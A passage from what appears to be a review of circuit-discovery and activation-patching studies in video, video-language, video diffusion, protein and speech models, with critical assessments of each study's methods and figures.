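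Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. When three models answered yes-or-no POPE questions wrongly, the right answer was the top-scoring word in some middle layer in 68 to 91 per cent of cases, yet patching those layers almost never corrected the answer. But the middle layers nearly always favoured "yes" when "yes" was right and almost never favoured "no" when "no" was right, so the result could reflect a general leaning towards "yes" rather than knowledge of the picture. The patching test is also weak, because Zhang took the replacement states from questions with the opposite right answer. That was the answer the model had already given by mistake, so there was little reason to expect the patch to correct it.

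In *Readout ≠ Recovery*, Juanico (2026) has Qwen3-VL 4B give the coordinates of a box around an object, then covers the object with a patch of the picture's average colour. Juanico ranks the 2,560 numbers in the model's final state twice, once by how much they contribute to the coordinates when the picture is intact and once by how much covering the object changes them. If the same numbers came top in both rankings, restoring the top of the first ranking should bring back the correct box.

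Restoring 500 numbers recovered 10.6 per cent of the lost performance with the first ranking, 11.0 per cent with the second, and about 8.8 per cent with random numbers, so the rankings barely differed. The difference was clearer with 1,000 numbers. The model found 24 per cent of the objects with the first ranking, 35 per cent with random numbers, and 41 per cent when Juanico chose the numbers most disturbed in each picture. However, the random sets varied so much that the 41 per cent is not reliably better than chance. Restoring half of all the numbers recovered most of the performance, whichever half was chosen. Because these replacements take place after the last layer, they show which numbers carry the corrected box but not how the model could compute it from a partly hidden object.

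Vankadaru and DuTell found a similar imbalance between removing information and restoring it. They used pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. In all eleven models, including the one with cross-attention, the evidence for the eagle reached the answer position between 53 and 74 per cent of the way through the network. They removed the 20 heads that contributed most to the answer matching the picture. Depending on the model, this reversed 2 to 25 per cent of the answers that had followed the picture, usually far more than removing random heads did. Amplifying the same heads corrected only 12 to 33 per cent of the answers that had not followed the picture. Restoring only the eagle in a blurred picture made answers follow the picture more often, but sharpening the eagle in a clear picture did not.

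## Video: time, length and the missing output

A video gives a transformer many more tokens than a photograph, and much of what happens in it can't be seen in any single frame. Both make a circuit harder to find and test. Most studies of video models therefore identify important tokens, layers or attention heads without testing a subgraph on its own. Some models also have no output that depends on the event a researcher wants to explain, so there is no behavior for a circuit to reproduce.

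### From frames to tokens

ViViT, short for Video Vision Transformer, cuts a clip into blocks that span both space and time. A common version takes 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels and uses blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long. That gives

(224 / 16) × (224 / 16) × (32 / 2) = 14 × 14 × 16 = 3,136 tokens

This version has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, so a clip has 3,136 × 144, or about 450,000, (head, position) pairs. The sentences about Mary and John have roughly 2,400. Patching every pair would take about 190 times as many runs. Each run would also be slower, because the MLP blocks have to process nearly 200 times as many tokens and the computation for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. Altogether, the search would take more than 30,000 times as much computation. Using a separate edge for each pair of positions that a head can connect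 would give ViViT about 1.4 billion edges.

Researchers can get around this in several ways, each with a drawback. They can give every component a single node for the whole clip, much as Vi-CD does for a whole picture. The number of edges then doesn't depend on the clip's length, but the circuit no longer shows when anything happened. Gradient methods such as EAP need only a few passes regardless of the number of edges, but they have to store activations for every token. Using fewer frames also helps, but the event may be missed if it falls between them.

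Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, attribute the small amount of mechanistic work on video to high computing costs and a lack of tools. Their toolkit gives researchers access to the activations of more than 75 vision and video transformers, including ViViT, and works with ACDC. It also includes more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders, mainly for the image models CLIP and DINO. In one version of CLIP, about 500 or more features were active per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 small. If ViViT's features were as dense, a single layer would have about 1.6 million active features for one clip. Nobody could read an attribution graph of that size without first merging most of its nodes.

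### Events that move and evidence that repeats

Events in videos don't line up the way the names do in the sentences about Mary and John. The ball might reach the pins in frame 15 of one bowling clip and frame 22 of another, so copying activations position by position could replace those for falling pins with those for an empty lane. Averaging activations at each position over many clips would also mix different stages of the event. Shifting one clip to line up the two impacts would shift everything else in it too.

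The evidence is also repetitive. A cup visible in one frame is usually visible in the next, so removing it from one frame may have no effect. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, faced a similar redundancy inside the model. They grouped neighbouring tokens with similar activations into tubes that follow a region through time, then grouped similar tubes from 30 videos into "concepts". Hiding one concept at a time had little effect on the model's performance, so they hid large random sets of concepts across all layers, thousands of times, and scored each concept by the average drop in performance across the trials in which it was hidden.

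In a model trained to track hidden objects, Kowal and colleagues found concepts for position in the early layers, for containers and collisions in the middle layers, and for objects that had gone out of sight in the late layers. They also compared four models trained for different purposes and found forty sets of matching concepts, with one concept from each model. The regions of the videos that these concepts covered overlapped by an average of 17.1 per cent within each set, compared with 0.6 per cent across all possible sets. This supports the idea that video models share features, but they didn't trace edges between the concepts, so they had no circuits to compare. Their method also has trouble with concepts that aren't confined to one area of the picture.

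They used the same scoring method to rank attention heads in an action classifier. For six kinds of action that involve spilling, removing the least important third of the heads raised accuracy from 37.1 to 41.4 per cent, and removing half raised it to 37.8. The pruned model needs less compute, but as with Anani and colleagues' certified image circuits, higher accuracy doesn't make it a faithful account of the original model.

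### Making a comparison clip

Two real clips of different events usually also differ in the people, lighting and camera movement. A researcher can avoid these extra differences by altering the original clip in one of several ways.

| Comparison clip | What stays the same | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame repeated | The objects in that frame | All motion stops | Anything visible only in other frames is lost |
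| Frames shuffled | Every frame | Order and smooth motion | The jumps are unnatural |
| Frames reversed | Every frame, and smooth motion | The direction of time | Many answers stay the same, and some events become impossible |
| A few frames edited | Everything outside the edit | One event | Real footage is hard to edit consistently |
| A second real clip | The general kind of scene | The event and much else | Nobody knows which difference matters |

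Shuffling a clip removes the order of events, but it also adds abrupt jumps. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, found that a simple classifier could tell shuffled clips from intact ones using a video model's activations from about a third of the way through the network. A search with shuffled clips could therefore pick out parts of the network that respond to the jumps, much as blacked-out patches led an image classifier to predict "crossword puzzle".

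*CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of reordering in models that answer questions about videos. It used only questions that each model answered correctly with the intact clip. The table shows the percentage still counted as correct.

| Model | Frames swapped locally | Frames shuffled | Clip reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, trained on video | 97.0 | 79.3 | 54.4 |
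| LLaVA-OneVision, trained on images | 97.4 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.6 | 89.1 | 79.4 |

Reversal has the largest effect, but these scores are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of stability, so they apparently kept the original answers. But if the question is what a person did first, reversing the clip changes the right answer, and a model that correctly followed the new order would lose marks.

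Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, make use of this change. They chose 50 clips with yes-or-no questions whose right answer flips on reversal, such as whether a person is moving downwards. Each pair therefore has the same frames, the same question and opposite right answers, which makes it a close counterpart to swapping a name. Patching image positions would still be awkward, since the start of one clip lines up with the end of the other, but Shin and colleagues avoid this by comparing only the last token of the prompt. At each layer they compute

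difference = ‖h_forward − h_reversed‖ / ‖h_forward‖

where h is the state at that token. In all three models tested, the difference peaks in the middle to late layers and then declines. When they kept the clips but asked whether the video was filmed indoors or outdoors, most of the peak disappeared. It therefore reflects the use of temporal order to answer the question, and not just any effect of running the clip backwards.

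Joseph, Garrido and colleagues used pairs of clips that differ even less. The pairs come from IntPhys, a collection of computer-generated clips in which an object may vanish, change shape or reverse its path. Each impossible clip has a possible partner that differs from it only at a single "breakpoint" frame. A graphics program can easily produce such closely matched pairs. With real footage, an inpainting model would have to fill in the same background in every frame, including shadows and reflections.

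### One strike and one gutter ball

Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, used two real ten-second bowling clips to look for a circuit that represents whether an action succeeded. In one clip the ball hits the pins, and in the other it rolls into the gutter. The model is a 12-layer ViViT trained on Kinetics-400, a collection of clips sorted by human action. It labels both clips "bowling", with a logit of 17.00 for the strike and 16.52 for the gutter ball.

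Chereddy first looked at where the model's class token attends. In the strike clip, head 8 of layer 10 attends to the ball and then, on impact, to the pins. In the other clip, it attends to the gutter and later to the pins still standing. Chereddy calls this head one of the model's "outcome-detectors", but the evidence here is attention maps from one pair of clips.

Next, Chereddy trained a simple classifier on the class token's activations at each layer to tell the two clips apart. The classifiers were 100 per cent accurate from layer 0 onwards. Chereddy regards this as a failed experiment, since the classifiers could use any superficial difference between the clips.

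A third measurement seemed more promising. Chereddy subtracted the gutter-ball activations from the strike activations and measured the length of the difference, which grew from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at the last layer. Chereddy calls this an "amplification cascade" and takes the late growth as a sign that the model is computing something more abstract than background texture.

Chereddy then zeroed the 313 tokens (a tenth of the total) that contributed most to the label "bowling". The label's logit fell by only 0.34 for the strike and 0.02 for the gutter ball. Chereddy concludes from this that the model represents the outcome in a hidden circuit, separate from the one that classifies the clip.

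Finally, Chereddy copied the output of one attention layer or MLP block at a time from the strike run into the gutter run. The table shows how much of the final difference each copy "recovered".

| Layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 50.2% | 57.5% |
| 6 | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| 7 | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| 8 | 37.7% | 42.1% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 43.4% |

The MLP blocks usually recovered more, so Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and MLP blocks combine it into the concept of success. No single block recovered everything, which Chereddy attributes to the circuit being spread over many layers.

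### What the bowling figures measure

These experiments don't establish a circuit for success. Wang and colleagues could test their circuit by checking whether it gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John", as GPT-2 small does. ViViT gives both bowling clips the same label, so it has no output about the outcome for a circuit to reproduce. Chereddy uses the difference between the final activations instead, but that also includes differences unrelated to the outcome, such as the bowler's clothes or the colour of the lane.

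The ablation shows that ViViT can recognise bowling without the 313 tokens, perhaps from the lane and the rest of the scene. Chereddy didn't measure whether the model could still tell a strike from a gutter ball without those tokens, so the result isn't evidence that a separate circuit distinguishes the two.

The difference may also grow simply because activations tend to get longer in later layers, as components add to the residual stream. If the activations for both clips become three times as long while the angle between them stays the same, the difference also becomes three times as long. Shin and colleagues divide by the activation's length for this reason, and in their models the result falls after its peak. ViViT may behave differently, but Chereddy's figures can't rule out longer activations as the cause. The reported rise of "over 300%" is also too high, since an increase from 75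 to 250 is about 230 per cent.

The recovery measure has a more serious fault. Write s for the difference between the two clips at the final layer and d for the change that a patch causes there. Chereddy computes

recovery = ‖d‖ / ‖s‖ × 100, with a minus sign if d · s is negative

This compares the lengths of the two vectors but almost ignores their directions. Suppose s is (10, 0) and d is (1, 5). The length of d is √26, or about 5.1, so the recovery is 51 per cent. Only the first coordinate of d lies along s, and it covers 10 per cent of the distance. The rest of the change moves the activations in a direction that leads to neither clip. Dividing d · s by ‖s‖² would give the correct 10 per cent.

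All 14 recoveries are positive, which would be surprising if the patches pushed in random directions, though even a tiny component along s makes the sign positive. A useful control would be to patch in activations from a second gutter ball. If that also "recovered" about half of the difference, the measure would be detecting the disturbance from mixing two clips.

The 14 figures sum to about 670 per cent, so they can't be shares of a whole. Some overlap is normal in patching, because changing an early block also changes the input to later ones. The overlap makes it hard to describe the circuit by assigning each block a portion of the result. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) cautions that an effect measured by patching one site can't, in general, be used to describe the rest of the circuit.

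Even if we accept the measure, the gap between MLP blocks and attention layers is small. MLP blocks average 50.5 per cent and attention layers 45.5, and in layer 10 attention scores higher. A larger effect also doesn't show that a block composes a concept rather than gathering evidence for one. To tell those roles apart, Chereddy would have to examine what each block reads and writes, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers.

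Chereddy acknowledges that the study uses only one pair of clips and one model, and that the circuit might depend on features such as background textures. Chereddy argues that detailed manual patching is impractical at scale, and that one example is enough to prove that a model can hold hidden knowledge about outcomes. One example would be enough if the difference in activations clearly concerned the outcome, but this isn't clear, so the experiment shows only that two different clips produce different activations, which is true of almost any pair. Running ACDC on many more clips, as Chereddy plans, would help rule out the influence of backgrounds, but ACDC would still need a score that depends on success.

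Some existing classifiers could provide the missing output. The action classifier that Kowal and colleagues studied was trained on Something-Something-v2, a dataset with separate classes for pouring something until it overflows and for trying to pour it into something but missing. A researcher could use the logit difference between two such classes as the output and test the circuit on clips that weren't used to find it.

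### Models that answer questions about videos

Video-language models don't have this problem, because a researcher can ask about the outcome and compare the scores of two answers. The frames usually enter the language model one after another, before the question. Eight frames of 144 tokens each take up 1,152 positions.

Zhang and colleagues studied what happens after that point in LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. In their paper, *CIRCUITPROBE*, "circuit" refers to a stage of the analysis rather than a subgraph. The first stage replaces some video tokens with an average token computed from 10,000 ImageNet pictures. This table shows the accuracy of the versions trained on video, where accuracy with the intact clip is 100 per cent.

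| Tokens replaced | Average number | LLaVA-NeXT, open question | LLaVA-NeXT, yes or no | LLaVA-OneVision, open question | LLaVA-OneVision, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 900 | 89.3 | 98.4 | 90.4 | 97.1 |
| Those showing the object | 354 | 17.3 | 62.3 | 60.8 | 78.8 |
| The object and a border two tokens wide | 634 | 7.4 | 44.9 | 51.7 | 63.0 |

The object's tokens clearly matter more than a larger number of random ones. However, the choice of questions exaggerates the effect, because Zhang and colleagues kept only examples that the model answered correctly with the object visible and wrongly with it masked.

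They also replaced the object's tokens with the embedding of its name, such as "towel" for each token that had shown part of a towel. The correct name brought accuracy on open questions back up from 17.3 to 82.9 per cent, while a wrong name lowered it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model relies on concepts in a form close to language. For questions that begin "Which object", there is a simpler explanation, because the inserted word may be the answer and the model only has to copy it.

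The second stage converts the video tokens' states into scores for words at every layer. The names of objects and actions become prominent only in the middle to late layers. In a clip of someone standing up, words related to "sitting" stay prominent for a while after the movement starts, and then "standing" replaces them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models describe successive frames and favour recent ones, without representing the change itself.

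They then looked for attention heads that combine information across time. If a head gives a share pₜ of its attention to frame t, the effective number of frames it uses is

n = 1 / Σₜ pₜ²

A head that splits its attention equally between two frames has n = 2, whether those frames are next to each other or at opposite ends of the clip. A second measure, the standard deviation of the attended times, distinguishes the two cases. If the times in a five-frame clip run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is 0.125 for the first two frames and 0.5 for the first and last. Heads counted as temporal if they scored high enough on both measures and attended enough to the video overall.

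Multiplying the outputs of these heads by a constant raised Qwen's accuracy on TempCompass, a benchmark about time and motion, from 73.6 to 76.0 per cent with 16 frames and from 74.6 to 75.4 per cent with 32. These results are for layers 20 to 25, the best of six ranges tested. The same change in late layers lowered the accuracy of the image-trained version of LLaVA-OneVision by up to one percentage point. These figures support a benefit only for some models in some layers, although Zhang and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent across models. The comparison is with the unaltered model, so the gain may not be specific to temporal heads.

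Kim, Kim and Han (2025) come closer to a test of sufficiency in *Map the Flow*. They block attention between chosen groups of tokens and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. The block covers nine layers at once, because information can bypass a narrower one through the residual stream. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) uses a similar approach, separately blocking attention between frames, within a frame, and from the text to the video.

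In a version of LLaVA-NeXT trained on videos, blocking attention between frames in the first half of the layers reduced accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly by 18 to 61 per cent, depending on the task. One answer changed from "stand up" to "sit on a chair". From such tests, Kim, Kim and Han derived a rough route in which information passes between frames in layers 6 to 15, from the frames to the question's tokens in layers 6 to 20, and from those tokens to the last token in layers 16 to 25.

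They then disabled nearly all other attention and ran the models on two benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on TVBench and the share of attention connections kept. Each control kept the same number of connections, but in random positions.

| Model | Connections kept | All attention | Chosen routes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 42% | 51.5 | 51.2 | 40.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 44% | 55.1 | 54.6 | 41.5 |
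| Mini-InternVL 4B | 40% | 56.0 | 56.0 | 41.0 |
| VideoLLaMA3 7B | 58% | 55.2 | 57.2 | 22.2 |

The chosen routes are sufficient for almost the same accuracy, and the second benchmark, TOMATO, gave similar results. But the routes are much coarser than a circuit, because Kim, Kim and Han chose whole ranges of layers and whole groups of tokens, and left every MLP block running. The random control is also a weak comparison, since scattered gaps in attention may damage the model's ability to read the question. The direct connections from the video to the last token were unnecessary, but the intact model may still use them, as Qwen3-VL does when it recognises objects in pictures.

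Shin and colleagues tested whether their three models use the information about temporal order that the researchers had measured in them. Stopping the last token from attending to earlier ones did the most damage in the layers where the difference between forward and reversed clips peaks. Taking that difference at its peak and adding it back in later layers raised average accuracy on TempCompass by 0.9 to 2.7 points, depending on the model. Subtracting it from Qwen2.5-VL lowered accuracy by 27.4 points on questions about the order of events and 36.3 points on questions about changing attributes, but by less than one point on questions about actions and speed. Subtraction works much like activation patching, because it moves the model's state towards that of the reversed clip. It is good evidence that the difference carries temporal order, but it doesn't show which heads or MLP blocks compute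 the difference.

### Video encoders with no answer to give

Some video models don't output labels or words. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 learn by predicting hidden parts of a video, either as internal representations or as pixels. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues studied the encoders of both models by training small classifiers, called probes, on the activations at each layer. The probes supply the missing output, but they can also pick up information that the encoder never uses.

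In V-JEPA 2, probes could first distinguish possible from impossible clips about a third of the way through the network, where their accuracy rose from near chance to between 85 and 95 per cent. In clips of a single moving ball, the ball's speed was readable from the first layers, but its direction only became readable at this depth. Local attention heads, which draw on nearby places and times, also appear there. The researchers suppressed local attention in those layers to test whether these heads mattered.

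| Attention suppressed | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby in both | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Local attention clearly matters more for motion than for recognising still pictures. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues also conclude that the two video tasks share a computational mechanism, but the table only partly supports this. Suppressing attention to nearby times reduced the judgement of possible and impossible clips to about chance while leaving direction mostly readable, and the combined suppression did nearly the opposite. Some of this may be because the rows suppress different ranges of attention, but the two tasks may also depend on different local heads.

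They also tried to change the motion direction that a probe reads from the activations. Changing one direction in activation space had almost no effect and left an average error of more than 80 degrees from the target. Changing dozens together reduced the error to less than half a degree. A search for a single "motion direction" feature would therefore miss most of the representation. However, they had used probes to find the directions they changed, so a change in the probe's reading is less surprising than a change in the model's own predictions would be. They say their methods show coarse causal influence rather than a complete circuit. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) builds on this work with further interventions in VideoMAE.

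### Motion in video generators

A video generator's output includes no single number that shows whether it got something right. Video diffusion models turn random noise into a video over many steps. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how one such model, Wan2.1, determines where a moving object should go. Its main example is a prompt for a basketball that falls onto a wooden floor and bounces.

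Wan2.1 uses cross-attention to bring the prompt's meaning into the video. Li and colleagues tracked the attention from each part of the video to the word "basketball". At first, the attention highlights several possible places for the ball in each frame. By about step 5 of 50, it has settled on one path.

To find the heads behind this, they needed a score. At each step the model predicts a velocity, which is the direction in which to change the noisy video. Their score is

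score = Σₚ M(p) · u(p)ᵀ Δu(p)

where p is a position in the video, M(p) is 1 where the ball ends up and 0 elsewhere, u is the predicted velocity with the prompt, and Δu is the difference that the prompt makes to the intact model's prediction. A head contributes more if removing it weakens the prompt's effect in the ball's final location. They estimated these contributions with attribution patching, then removed groups of heads and watched the resulting videos.

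| Attention follows the ball's path | Estimated contribution | Effect of removing the heads |
|---|---|---|
| No | Low | No motion, but the path is unchanged if the heads in the first two layers stay |
| No | High | Path unchanged |
| Yes | High | Path collapses |
| Yes | Low | Slight shift at the start, path otherwise unchanged |

Only the small group of heads with both properties had a large effect on the path, so neither an attention map nor an estimated contribution was enough on its own to identify the heads that plan the motion. Li and colleagues report that the same four groups appeared with most other prompts and random seeds. Because they took the ball's location from a video the model had already generated, the test only identifies heads that support the path in that video, whether or not that path is physically possible.

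They trace many impossible paths to self-attention, which coordinates the frames. The model's position encoding makes each place attend mostly to the same place in other frames. If the ball settles too early at a point in mid-air, this attention can pull it to the same point in neighbouring frames, so the ball hangs there. Weakening the preference for nearby places during the first five steps raised the model's physical plausibility score on the VideoPhy benchmark from 29.5 to 39.9 per cent. This supports their explanation, but the intervention changes all the self-attention layers and doesn't isolate a circuit.

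Other studies choose motion heads mainly by their attention patterns. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) separates heads that connect frames from heads that work within one. *Training-free steering of video diffusion models for functional object interaction* (2026) selects ten heads using 46 scenes in which the generated object moved correctly. It excludes some of the highest-scoring candidates because they pointed the same way in every scene, whatever the object was doing.

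*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) tested such a selection more strictly, following a plan registered before any videos were generated. Removing the heads that had specialised during training reduced motion, but so did removing ten random heads, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.062). The quality score was also misleading, because a model could improve it by generating a video in which hardly anything moved. The score measured how badly each frame matched the previous one after correcting for movement, and this error fell almost exactly in step with the amount of motion.

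## Sound, time series, proteins, robot actions and image generation

Wang and colleagues found the indirect object circuit by swapping one token for another and comparing the model's scores for two answers. Almost the same method can be used on a protein model. Speech and time series are continuous signals, so their tokens are slices of a recording or blocks of numbers. Robot models produce movements, and image generators run one network dozens of times to make a single picture. The table lists these settings in the same order, from the one that needs the fewest changes to the text procedure to the one that needs the most.

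| Setting | Tokens | A possible comparison input | What a researcher can score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | Single amino acids | Some amino acids swapped, same length | Probability of the right amino acid |
| Speech | Short slices of sound | The same sentence with one word changed | Logits for words, or an added classifier |
| Time series | Blocks of values, or rounded values | The same noise with one property changed | Difference between two forecasts |
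| Robot actions | Image patches and words | The same picture with one word of the instruction changed | Difference between two movements |
| Image generation | Words and patches of a noisy picture | The same starting noise with one word of the prompt changed | The change predicted at each step, or the finished picture |

### A protein circuit from start to finish

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each of the 20 standard kinds as a letter. A protein language model treats each letter as a token and learns to fill in hidden ones. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, though mutations often make the copies differ. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, use to complete these repeats.

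The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy of a repeated segment, so that the protein model ESM-3 could recover it from the other copy. ESM-3 filled in the right amino acid in 99.8 per cent of cases for random sequences with a repeat inserted, 99.0 per cent for natural proteins with identical copies, and 79.0 per cent for natural proteins whose copies differ in up to half of their positions. For the circuit search, the researchers kept only proteins that the model handled well.

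To make the comparison input, the researchers left the copy with the hidden letter unchanged and replaced every amino acid in the other copy using BLOSUM62, a standard table that scores how readily evolution exchanges one amino acid for another. For example, KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG became RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA. Both have 16 letters, so every position lines up. As a check, they also altered a segment on the opposite side of the hidden letter, at the same distance, which harmed the model's predictions much less.

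Pomerants and colleagues searched for circuits whose nodes were attention heads and MLP blocks. They used a node version of EAP-IG to rank the nodes on 500 pairs of sequences by their effect on the log probability of the correct amino acid. They then tested circuits of increasing size on 500 other pairs, setting everything outside the circuit to its value on the comparison input. They measured faithfulness with the same ratio as MIB and called a circuit sufficient if it scored above 85 per cent.

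In ESM-3, about 14 per cent of the components were enough for identical repeats and 17 per cent for approximate ones. In ESM-C, the figure was about 25 per cent for each. The ESM-3 circuits for approximate repeats averaged 158 of the 1,152 attention heads but included nearly all the MLP blocks. Pomerants and colleagues then ranked the neurons inside those blocks and found that about 3 per cent of them were enough to keep faithfulness at roughly 80 per cent.

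They ran the whole search five times on different samples. Of the 180 heads that appeared in any ESM-3 circuit for approximate repeats, 149 appeared in at least four of the five runs, compared with only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons. Li and Subramani found the same trade-off in language models, where circuits of components were steadier than circuits of neurons.

The circuit for approximate repeats also did at least as well on identical repeats as the circuits found for identical repeats, but those circuits did not fully recover performance on approximate repeats. The approximate-repeat circuit's larger size may partly explain this, but the result suggests that one mechanism handles both kinds.

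The 149 heads fell into three groups. In the largest, 99 heads attend to positions a fixed distance away. Another 43 favour particular amino acids. The remaining 7 are induction heads, which attend from the hidden letter to the matching position in the other copy and raise the probability of the amino acid there. An induction head in GPT-2 small can use the current token to find an earlier occurrence of it, but in the protein model the current token is hidden. The model therefore has to line up the two copies using the surrounding letters, and the fixed-distance heads and early neurons appear to supply that context.

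The induction heads, in the middle layers, are the first group to raise the right answer's score, and MLP blocks raise it further later on. Many neurons that are active inside repeats lower that score, much as the negative name movers do.

### Labels that only a biologist can check

Neurons in a protein model are harder to interpret than a name mover, which simply copies names. Few readers know that isoleucine and valine are chemically similar and often replace each other, so few could tell that a neuron that responds to both has detected something meaningful. Pomerants and colleagues therefore compared each neuron with a list of biological concepts, such as single amino acids, groups with similar charge or size, and groups that are interchangeable according to BLOSUM62. They gave each neuron the label that best separated its strong activations from its weak ones.

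A method like this always returns some best match, and it can't find a concept that isn't on the list. Pomerants and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and their later analysis used only neurons that matched their label well. Both the comparison inputs and some of the labels also came from BLOSUM62, which could have biased the search towards neurons that fit those labels. When they shuffled the letters of the second copy instead, the search found 83 per cent of the same neurons, and 74 per cent of those with biological labels, so most of the pattern doesn't depend on BLOSUM62.

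A copy altered with BLOSUM62 is still chemically similar to the original, so parts of the model outside the circuit may be able to use that similarity to line up the two copies. This could be why BLOSUM62 gave the smallest circuits of the four replacement methods compared. But these circuits were about as faithful when tested with the other three methods, so anything they leave out is probably small.

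This is one of the most thorough circuit studies outside text and images. But its main test is faithfulness, which can't reveal whether the circuit is missing backup parts, and the circuit covers only repeats that the model completes reliably. ESM-3's accuracy was 45 per cent on copies of up to 10 letters with more than a quarter of the letters changed. The estimated contribution of the induction heads fell sharply once 30 to 40 per cent of the letters had changed in copies of 10 letters, but only at 75 to 80 per cent in copies of 30. The earlier drop in short copies may explain the failures, but this is only a correlation.

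### Speech with one word changed

A speech model cuts a recording into short slices and turns each one into a vector. The slices don't correspond to words, and they don't come from a fixed list. Changing a word can also change the recording's length, which shifts everything after that word.

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the procedure used for text by studying models that take speech as input and answer in words. A synthetic voice read pairs of sentences that differed in one fact, such as whether Stoppard had been married two or three times. The models, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, chose between two answers, so the score was an ordinary logit difference. The researchers used attention heads and MLP neurons as nodes and ranked them with EAP-IG. Circuits with 20 per cent of the nodes in Qwen2-Audio and 10 per cent in Ultravox had a faithfulness above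 0.8.

Circuits for the spoken sentences were generally less faithful than circuits of the same size for written ones. Cho and colleagues swapped parts between the two and found, as Nikankin and colleagues had for pictures, that the parts that process the question and produce the answer were interchangeable, but the parts that process the data were not. In Ultravox, the data parts could not replace each other even though they shared many nodes, with a normalised overlap above 0.4.

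They then gave the models a recording and a text that contradicted each other. The models followed the recording in 18 to 44 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of fact. After the researchers removed the text circuit, the models followed it in 67 to 95 per cent. Cho and colleagues conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the sound. The experiment shows that the models still had usable information from the recording. It doesn't establish suppression, because with only two possible answers, removing the evidence for one would favour the other anyway.

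### When the search itself learns the task

Many speech models do not output words. HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0 are encoders that turn a recording into vectors for other programs to use, so a researcher has to add a classifier before there is any behaviour to explain. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) did this for several tasks, including recognising which of 15 vowels a speaker pronounced.

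Their method, DiscoGP, learns a mask by gradient descent, much as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-2, but the mask covers individual weights as well as edges. It needs no comparison recording. For vowels in HuBERT, the mask kept 7.6 per cent of the weights and 3.3 per cent of the edges.

As a control, Wei and colleagues ran the same search on a network with random weights, and the last column of the table shows the results. All figures are percentage accuracy on test recordings.

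| Task | Encoder | Whole encoder | Circuit | Circuit in a random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | HuBERT | 79.8 | 89.2 | 77.3 |
| Vowels | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3 | 85.6 | 74.3 |
| Consonants | HuBERT | 78.2 | 79.4 | 57.4 |
| Consonants | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 48.1 | 81.2 | 57.6 |
| Spoken keywords | HuBERT | 97.8 | 91.4 | 79.7 |
| Spoken keywords | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 89.8 | 94.1 | 78.1 |
| Faked speech | HuBERT | 95.0 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
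| Faked speech | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 92.0 | 88.7 | 89.0 |

Wei and colleagues cite the gap between the last two columns as evidence that the circuits reflect what the encoders learned in training. The gap is large for most tasks, so training clearly matters. But choosing which weights to keep is itself a way of training a network. In a network with random weights, the search found a circuit that recognised 77 per cent of vowels, 19 points more than the whole of Wav2Vec 2.0.

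A circuit that scores 30 points higher than its model also isn't a faithful account of that model. Wei and colleagues suggest that the extra training may work somewhat like fine-tuning. That would explain the higher scores, but it also weakens the claim that the intact encoder already used these circuits. When they swapped in a classifier with fixed random weights, the results hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the relevant computation is in the encoder, but it could equally mean that training fitted the mask to whichever classifier was used.

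### Whisper and other sounds

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribes speech into text, so its output has logits for words. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) used probes, patching and ablation on Whisper but did not test a circuit for sufficiency. Its clearest result concerns a fault in which Whisper keeps repeating a phrase. On 102 recordings prone to this fault, patching the cross-attention in layer 23 of the decoder stopped 76 per cent of the loops, and intervening on a single head in layer 18 stopped 78 per cent. The head matters for the fault, but many other parts may be needed to produce a loop.

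They also studied sentences in which the speaker says an unexpected word, such as "white lice", and Whisper writes the likelier "white rice". Replacing activations with those from white noise restored the spoken word in 136 of 153 errors. This figure apparently counts an error as corrected if any of the patches they tried worked, which raises the success rate. White noise also removes the whole sentence, so a recording of the same voice saying "rice" would be a closer match. The effect could then be measured as the difference between the logits for the two words.

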